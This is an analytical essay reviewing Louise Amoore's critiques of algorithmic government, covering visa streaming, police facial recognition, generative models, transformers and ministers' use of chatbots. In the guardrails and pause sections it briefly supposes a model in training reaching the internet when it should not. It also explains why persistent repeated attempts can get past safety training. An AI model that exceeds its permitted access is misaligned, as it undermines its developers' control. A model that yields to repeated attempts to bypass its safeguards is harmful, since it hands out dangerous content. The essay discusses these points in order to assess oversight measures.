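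A written rule that flags everyone without recent travel would have the same effect, so proxies are not unique to machine learning. But somebody has to think of a written rule, and an applicant's lawyer can read it, whereas a model picks up the proxy without anyone intending it. To detect the proxy, the Home Office would have to compare how often the model flags applicants of each nationality, which means keeping nationality for checking after removing it from the inputs.

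### The indefinite trial

In older software engineering, as Amoore describes it, developers worked through a list of tests and corrected the errors they found. She argues that machine-learning systems remain in testing. A police force tries one out in a public place, adjusts the threshold based on the results, and then tries it somewhere else. The people who walk past are in effect test subjects, and the force can keep postponing a decision about whether the system should exist.

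Her example is the case of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom South Wales Police scanned with facial recognition cameras while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. This system did use machine learning. It compared passing faces with a watchlist, using software that its manufacturer, NEC, had trained on a large set of faces, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*.

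Amoore writes that each trial stored Bridges's biometric data and modified the sensitivity of the model. According to the court's media summary, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020), the software automatically deleted any face that did not match. The police could change the threshold, but nobody can retrain a model on deleted faces, so the case does not show a system that learns from the crowd.

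Bridges won his appeal in August 2020 on three grounds. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. This also made the force's data protection assessment deficient. As the Law Gazette reported, the police had not done enough to make sure the software had no racial or gender bias. The judges rejected the argument that scanning Bridges was disproportionate.

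The police lost because they had not tried hard enough to find out whether the software was biased; the judges did not find that it was. The equality duty, as Goudie (2020) points out in *PSED*, governs how an authority reaches a decision and not the outcome. Amoore quotes the expert witness, Anil Jain, on the higher error rates of such systems for women and ethnic minorities, but Jain acknowledged that he could not comment on whether this system discriminated. NEC regarded its training data as commercially confidential.

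The strongest evidence for the indefinite trial comes from the lower court's ruling, which Amoore does not discuss. In 2019 the High Court dismissed the equality claim, partly because the police were still reviewing the matter, which it called the right approach "in the context of a trial process". Calling the deployments a trial had therefore excused the force from checking for bias before it started. Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, slides by a lawyer at the civil liberties group Liberty, counts 70 deployments. The Court of Appeal then held that a lack of evidence was no excuse, so the force could no longer use the trial label as a defence.

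In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested a later version of the software. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.6 and above, but at lower thresholds black people were more likely to be falsely matched. Amoore is therefore right that moving a threshold can change who is affected by the errors. The test also shows that the police could have measured this years earlier.

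The visa tool's replacement is an equally good example of an endless trial, and it also involves no machine learning. The Home Office introduced it in August 2020 as an "interim" solution. More than two years later, ICIBI found that no version of the policy explained why it was interim, how long it would last or what would succeed it. UK Visas and Immigration's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023) records that the department eventually responded by changing the name.

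### Cambridge Analytica and the A-level grades

Amoore opens the article with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and had acquired data from millions of Facebook profiles. She says that deep neural networks sorted voters into groups, and that the campaign used the results to discourage black Americans from voting. She also refers to "the deep neural networks powering the Vote Leave campaign". She relies mainly on a memoir by Christopher Wylie, Cambridge Analytica's former head of research, and an investigation by Channel 4 News.

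Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, reported on the company to a parliamentary committee in October 2020. Her investigators found that it had used machine learning, perhaps including neural networks, built largely from ready-made, widely available software. Some of its staff doubted the accuracy of the results, and Denham thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. She found no significant involvement in the referendum beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. Vote Leave had hired a different company, AggregateIQ, for its online advertising. These findings give little support to the idea that deep learning helped bring about Brexit, though trying to keep black voters at home was serious however well the model worked.

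The grading algorithm that students protested against in 2020 was rules-based, as Amoore acknowledges, but it is the clearest case of retroactive design among her examples. The exam regulator, Ofqual, wanted the national distribution of A-level grades to stay close to that of previous years, and individual results had to fit. The algorithm adjusted each school's past grades for the current students' earlier exam results, then assigned them in the order teachers had ranked the students. Almost 40 per cent of grades in England were lower than the teachers' assessments. Writing in *The Guardian* in August 2020, Amoore called the students' demand to "ditch the algorithm" the future of political protest.

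### Interruption

Amoore proposes resistance through "interruption", which she takes from the playwright Bertolt Brecht. Brecht wanted actors to perform a choice so that the audience could also see what the character might have done instead. Amoore wants people to treat a model's output similarly, by finding the points where it could have gone another way and insisting that each was a political decision. She prefers the word to "disruption", which she associates with the technology industry. She also wants a model's weights to feel heavier, so that anyone adjusting one has to think of the refused visa or the face captured at a protest.

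She adds that resistance must name harms "beyond the conventions of privacy, data protection, and existing bodies of rights". Yet in her own examples, JCWI's challenge relied on the Equality Act, and Bridges's on privacy, data protection and equality law. JCWI's case also did much of what interruption is meant to do by forcing the government to admit in a letter that nationality was one of the factors. Amoore also works partly through official channels, including her seat on the government's biometrics and data ethics committee.

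These successes look like evidence against foreclosure, the closing off of political claims that Amoore described in *Cloud Ethics*. People made claims that no model had predicted, and the authorities backed down. Amoore answers that even when a court finds a trial unlawful, or an agency removes a racist input, "still nothing revolutionary can emerge", because designers can always adjust the system and carry on. This is roughly what happened in two of the cases. South Wales Police changed its policies and resumed using facial recognition, and the Home Office resumed singling out nationalities. But agencies that lose in court tend to do the same thing again more carefully, whether or not they use an algorithm.

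The answer also makes the theory very hard to refute, because failed and successful challenges would both be evidence of foreclosure. A testable version would have to rule something out, such as a government under pressure abandoning an algorithm instead of adjusting it. The A-level protests would refute that version, because ministers scrapped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades. Amoore could reply that learned models are different from Ofqual's algorithm, which consisted of written rules that its opponents could study. But the visa tool also consisted of written rules, so this reply would leave Bridges as the only one of her successful challenges that concerned a learned model.

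## Large language models and their use in government, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the visa tool and the police cameras, which each did one job, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) can attempt almost any job described in words. In *A world model*, Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) ask what happens to politics when governments adopt something so general.

The title comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks current AI systems lack an internal model of how the world works and need one to cope with situations their training didn't cover. Amoore and her co-authors reply that generative AI already has a model of the world, by which they mean a way of ordering the world that shapes what officials think they can know and do. LeCun uses the phrase for an ability to predict, for example, that a cup will fall. Amoore and her co-authors identify four parts of this ordering,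 each tied to a technique, and repeat that the technique resonates with the politics but does not cause it.

### Generative models and three ways to attack

A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative model learns the joint probability p(x,y), which is how often each input and label occur together. Suppose an army has 100 photographs of vehicles:

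| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Car | 5 | 75 | 80 |

The discriminative model learns that a truck has a 75 per cent chance of being military. The generative model learns how often each combination appears, for example that 15 per cent of all the photographs show military trucks. Since 20 per cent show trucks of any kind, dividing 15 by 20 gives the same 75 per cent. The generative model can also produce new examples in realistic proportions. The 75 per cent alone isn't enough for this, because it doesn't indicate how common trucks are.

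Ordinary text comes without labels, so a language model estimates the probability of a whole passage, one word at a time:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂|w₁) × … × p(wₙ|w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the predicted probability of the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) given the words before it. The right answer is the word that actually comes next in the text, so developers can train on huge amounts of text without paying anyone to label it. To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

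The political claim is that an official may treat a generative model's answer as a discovery when it is partly a product of choices about training. Critics can attack a classifier's labels because somebody chose them, but a generative model lacks such labels, so its answer seems to come from a structure within the data. That seems a real danger, although companies also train their chatbots on human judgements of good and bad answers, which critics can attack too.

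The paper's main example is a promotional video by Palantir, an American software company. In the video, an operator is monitoring Eastern Europe when a classifier reports unusual military activity. The operator asks a language model for three ways to target the enemy equipment, and the model suggests an air asset, long-range artillery and a tactical team.

The video shows that Palantir was offering armies a system that turns a request in plain English into a list of ways to attack. Amoore and colleagues infer that the model samples these from a joint distribution of many data sources, which "radically forecloses" alternatives such as de-escalation. But the software may just have looked up some records and passed them to the language model, and the operator had already excluded de-escalation by asking for three ways to target the equipment. The paper describes the output as "genuinely novel",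 but the three options were aircraft, artillery and ground troops, which most officers would probably have suggested. A simpler worry is that a commander in a hurry may still choose from the three options on the screen without asking for others.

The paper also applies the argument to the National Health Service, which awarded Palantir a £350 million data contract in November 2023. It gives no example of a generative model affecting a clinical decision there, so this part of the argument is a forecast.

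### Latent space and the asylum interviews

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. An autoencoder, one kind of generative model, compresses these into perhaps 100 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, so the 100 numbers come to represent whatever matters most for rebuilding the picture, such as the angle of a face. All possible settings of these numbers make up the latent space. Similar pictures usually lie near each other in it, and a point between two faces can produce a third face that is not a real person's.

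Other image generators learn to turn random points in a latent space into pictures. The paper describes how Radford, Metz and Chintala tested one in 2016 by "walking" through the space in small steps. If objects gradually appeared or vanished, the model had probably learned something about scenes, whereas sudden jumps would have suggested that it had memorised its training pictures.

Critics such as the writer Ted Chiang have compared a language model to a blurry copy of the web. Amoore and colleagues think this comparison misses how productive compression is, and quote Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that compressing data well must extract "all the hidden secrets" in it. But Sutskever was referring to a different kind of compression from an autoencoder's, which passes data through a narrow latent space. A word to which a model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits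 to store, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better prediction therefore makes the file smaller, whether or not the model has a narrow latent space. The paper doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of compression, which makes its account of language models less exact than its account of images.

The paper argues that governments come to believe a population has hidden tendencies, which enough data and compression will reveal. In 2023 the British Home Office invited AI developers to a three-day "hackathon" to look for ways of cutting the backlog of asylum applications. The call mentioned thousands of hours of past asylum interviews, in which developers might "identify trends". This is good evidence of the belief. The paper also infers that a model would compress accounts of torture and flight into latent features, and that these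 would become the key factors in future decisions, though it concedes that it cannot observe an asylum latent space directly. It overstates the purpose of the event, which was a search for ideas, by describing it as procurement of language models for asylum decisions.

The third example is a prompt from a study by Stanford researchers. It states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The model, GPT-3, continued with "Polish". According to Amoore and colleagues, nobody had explicitly trained the model to know Curie's nationality, and it had learned the "latent concept" of nationality between the examples. But the model could hardly have produced "Polish" unless its training text had linked Curie with Poland. What it took from the prompt was the type of answer wanted, since "a physicist" would have been equally true. In the Stanford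 researchers' theory, the model behaves roughly as if it were averaging over possible concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The first two sentences make "nationality" a much more probable concept than "profession", and the model's stored associations do the rest.

The paper claims that deleting nationality from a government model's inputs won't remove its influence. The Curie example supports this, but for a simpler reason than the paper gives. A language model can often infer nationality from a name, and an asylum interview contains many other clues. The paper adds that nobody may be able to trace a discriminatory output to particular data points. But an auditor can test for discrimination without tracing it, by changing the applicant's country and checking whether the answer changes.

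### Attention and the broken sequence

Older language models processed a sentence word by word and kept a running summary, which tended to lose the beginning of a long sentence. In 2014, researchers improved translation from English to French by reversing the order of the English words, which brought the first English words closer to the first French ones. In 2017, the transformer design (the "T" in GPT) removed the running summary.

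A transformer gives each word three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query with the keys of the words it may draw on, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d standing for the length of a key, the formula is:

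Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into weights. In "The family lost the visa because it", the weights for "it" might be 0.7 on "visa", 0.1 on "family" and the rest on other words. The formula does not include the distance between words, so developers add information about position separately. During training, a computer can process all the words of a text at once.

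Amoore and colleagues see the transformer as a change in how power orders things. Algorithms used to be sequences of steps, and the transformer both keeps the sequence and breaks it up. Governments could come to think that they need only enough data and a way to pick out the parts that deserve attention for relationships to emerge between things nobody had thought to connect.

This argument rests more on the wording than on the technique. The transformer's inventors used "global" dependencies to mean dependencies across a whole input, such as a paragraph. The paper moves from there to policing, cancer treatment and military strategy. It also uses the phrase "causal links", but attention weights measure how much one position draws on another inside the model, not whether one thing in the world causes another. GPT models also still generate text from left to right, one token at a time.

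Its evidence that the belief exists is better. A genomics scientist who used transformers said that people had written the rules of chess and Go but not those of biology, so that "in a sense we have moved to radical empiricism". The same attitude is more worrying in policing, because a laboratory can test a surprising relationship by experiment before anyone uses it to treat a patient, whereas a police force can seldom test one before acting on it.

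### Zero-shot politics

The "P" in GPT refers to pre-training, in which developers train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of general text. They can then fine-tune it for one purpose by training it further on a smaller set of examples. BioBERT, for biology, and FinBERT, for finance, were fine-tuned from the same general model. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could often do without fine-tuning. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt (few-shot) or just describe the task (zero-shot).

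"Zero-shot politics" is the paper's term for governing by applying a general model to each new situation without data specific to it. When an agency fine-tunes a model on its own immigration records, critics can ask for those records and look for discrimination. If the agency only writes a prompt, it has no such records to hand over. I think this is the paper's best point about accountability.

Zero-shot learning removes the need for labelled data in training, but the agency still needs labelled examples to test whether the model works, and a regulator could insist on seeing that test.

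The name also fits the paper's own cases badly, because both involved plenty of data specific to the task. According to the paper, Palantir's language model was fine-tuned on military doctrine, logistics and battle dynamics, and drew on live information. The Home Office wanted to use its archive of interviews.

### Guardrails and pauses

Guardrails are measures developers use to stop a model from producing harmful output, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Amoore and colleagues doubt that guardrails can do much, and cite the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI admitted that the potential to generate harmful content would "remain latent" after safety training. They connect this with latent space, although OpenAI seems to have meant only that the model was still capable of producing such content and might do so.

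OpenAI's admission matters, but how much depends on who is using the model. Suppose safety training cuts the rate at which a model gives dangerous instructions from 50 per cent of requests to 1 per cent. Most people who try once will then fail, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Companies can deal with persistent users in other ways, such as closing their accounts, which work regardless of what remains inside the model.

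In 2023 many people called for a pause in developing the most powerful models. The paper calls such responses "manifestly insufficient" because they treat the model as an external object that somebody can control or ban. The model's way of governing could keep spreading even under strict limits on the technology, because officials who had learned to look for hidden tendencies in populations would continue with whatever tools they had. Amoore and her co-authors also say that when leading developers talk about future harms, they displace their own political responsibility in the present.

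Even if all of this is true, limits on training and release could still prevent a good deal of harm. If a developer finds that a model in training can reach the internet when it should not, pausing the training until the gap is closed gives the model less chance to do damage outside. A review before release could keep a model that gives dangerous instructions away from the public until the developer has dealt with the problem.

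A pause of that kind would deal with a present fault, so the criticism that it uses the future to avoid present problems wouldn't apply. But it would not settle whether a ministry should use a language model on asylum claims. The paper gives good reason to consider a pause insufficient, but much less reason to think it is not worth having.

The paper's own hopes for resistance are dated, because they rest partly on what transformers could not do in 2024, such as handle data unlike their training data or solve compositional tasks, which require combining several simpler steps (multiplying two long numbers, for example). The paper links these failings to the unattributable, Amoore's term for what escapes an algorithm's description. Many of them have since shrunk, and models now get through far longer chains of reasoning, so the claim that a model can't multiply no longer works as an argument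 against a government's use of it.

The other half of the hope has held up better. Amoore and her co-authors say that any claim to have found the underlying distribution must allow for other distributions and discarded alternatives. Even a model that made no mistakes would answer only the question it was asked.

### The prompt and the red box

British ministers receive their official papers in a red box. Civil servants choose the papers, and the minister reads them, often at night, and returns them with decisions. In 2024 the Cabinet Office began trying out an AI "red box", which became known as Redbox, to draft replies to parliamentary questions. The tool is the central case in *Politics of the prompt* (2025), in which Amoore and colleagues examine prompting at a time when bureaucratic and democratic government is changing. They argue that prompting changes which questions a government can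 ask.

*A world model* had already argued that a prompt makes some of a language model's possible responses more probable than others, and so steers the user towards one part of the data and away from the rest. On this reasoning, if officials use a model when they consider whether to close a hospital or how to reduce child poverty, the model will already have shaped the range of options they consider.

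An official might ask a model, for instance, which of three hospitals a region should close. The model will probably compare costs, travel times and the state of the buildings, and may never mention keeping all three open. If the official asks how the region could keep them open, the model writes a different memo. Civil servants have always framed questions for ministers, and a traditional submission could omit the same option just as easily. But it usually passed through several people, any of whom might have said that this was the wrong question, whereas one person with a model can go from a prompt to a finished draft in under a minute.

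Carrigan's *How do government ministers use ChatGPT?* (2026) quotes several prompts by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. New Scientist obtained them through a freedom of information request. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, and ChatGPT suggested The Infinite Monkey Cage and The Naked Scientists. He also asked why small and medium-sized businesses had been so slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT listed ten problems hindering them.

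The second exchange is the sort of thing Amoore has in mind. The question is based on the assumption that the businesses are too slow, and answering it with a list of obstacles means accepting that assumption. Some of the businesses may have looked at AI and sensibly decided to wait. But a minister responsible for promoting technology presumably thought they were too slow before opening ChatGPT, and might have put the same question to an official.

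The non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, attributes more of the influence to the chatbot's answer. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (2026) points out that a chatbot's output omits things and presents some claims as "consensus" while dismissing others. The output depends on training and fine-tuning as well as on the wording of the question, and politicians with tight deadlines may not notice this. AlgorithmWatch's own tests of chatbots were small, so they are better evidence of how such influence could work than of how much there is. The paper does suggest that the prompt, which gives *Politics of the prompt* its title, is only part of the problem, since two models can answer the same prompt differently.

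Officials have used language models for more than drafting memos. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an article in the New Statesman, reports that text written by a language model has entered an act of parliament. When the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to write laws with AI, British officials were amused because they had already done it, but they decided not to tell the public. The model's text may not have changed what the law does, since a minister may have settled the policy beforehand. But because officials kept its use secret, nobody outside government could check this or ask what the prompt had been.

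Dunn is also concerned about dependence on American and Chinese models. Burkhardt and Rieder (2024), in *Foundation models are platform models*, connect prompting with the economics of AI, which *A world model* mostly leaves out. A company that retrains its model can change the answers that every department using it receives, even if no official has changed a prompt.

The Institute for Government, a London think tank, is more hopeful. Its *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* identifies risks as well as benefits but argues that the civil service should change along with the technology. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly takes a similar view, predicting that tools like Redbox will immediately affect some tasks, while officials will, for now, keep using their own judgement to navigate competing interests.

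Amoore would presumably reject that division, because whoever summarises the evidence influences the judgement that follows. She is right that summary and judgement are hard to separate, though this is also true when a junior official writes the summary. To settle the matter, a department could give the same problem to two groups of officials, one with Redbox and one without, and count how many different options reached the minister. If the Redbox group consistently offered fewer, or if several departments' memos began to resemble each other, Amoore's claim would have strong support. The evidence so far shows that officials use these tools and sometimes keep quiet about it, but not that the range of options has narrowed.

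Departments could meanwhile keep each prompt on file with the advice it produced. The release of Kyle's prompts shows that this is practicable.

### The Leverhulme Centre

Amoore can now pursue such questions at the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, which opened at Durham on 1 October 2025 with her as director. The Leverhulme Trust, a research charity, funds the centre. In *Human Life in the Age of Algorithms*, the centre gives its guiding question as "how do we wish to live with and alongside algorithmic technologies?"

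The Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life has four programmes: generativity, image and language, being human, and synthetic worlds. The generativity programme continues the argument of *A world model*. The centre advertised for seven research fellows, with applications due by 30 January 2026, and encouraged people from different disciplines to apply, including language researchers who wanted to learn how large language models work. It also planned an event in 2026 on how generative AI and the prompt affect politics.

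The guiding question is more open than much of Amoore's writing about foreclosure, since it assumes that people can still choose how to live with these systems. It also allows for the answer that some offices should not use some of them.
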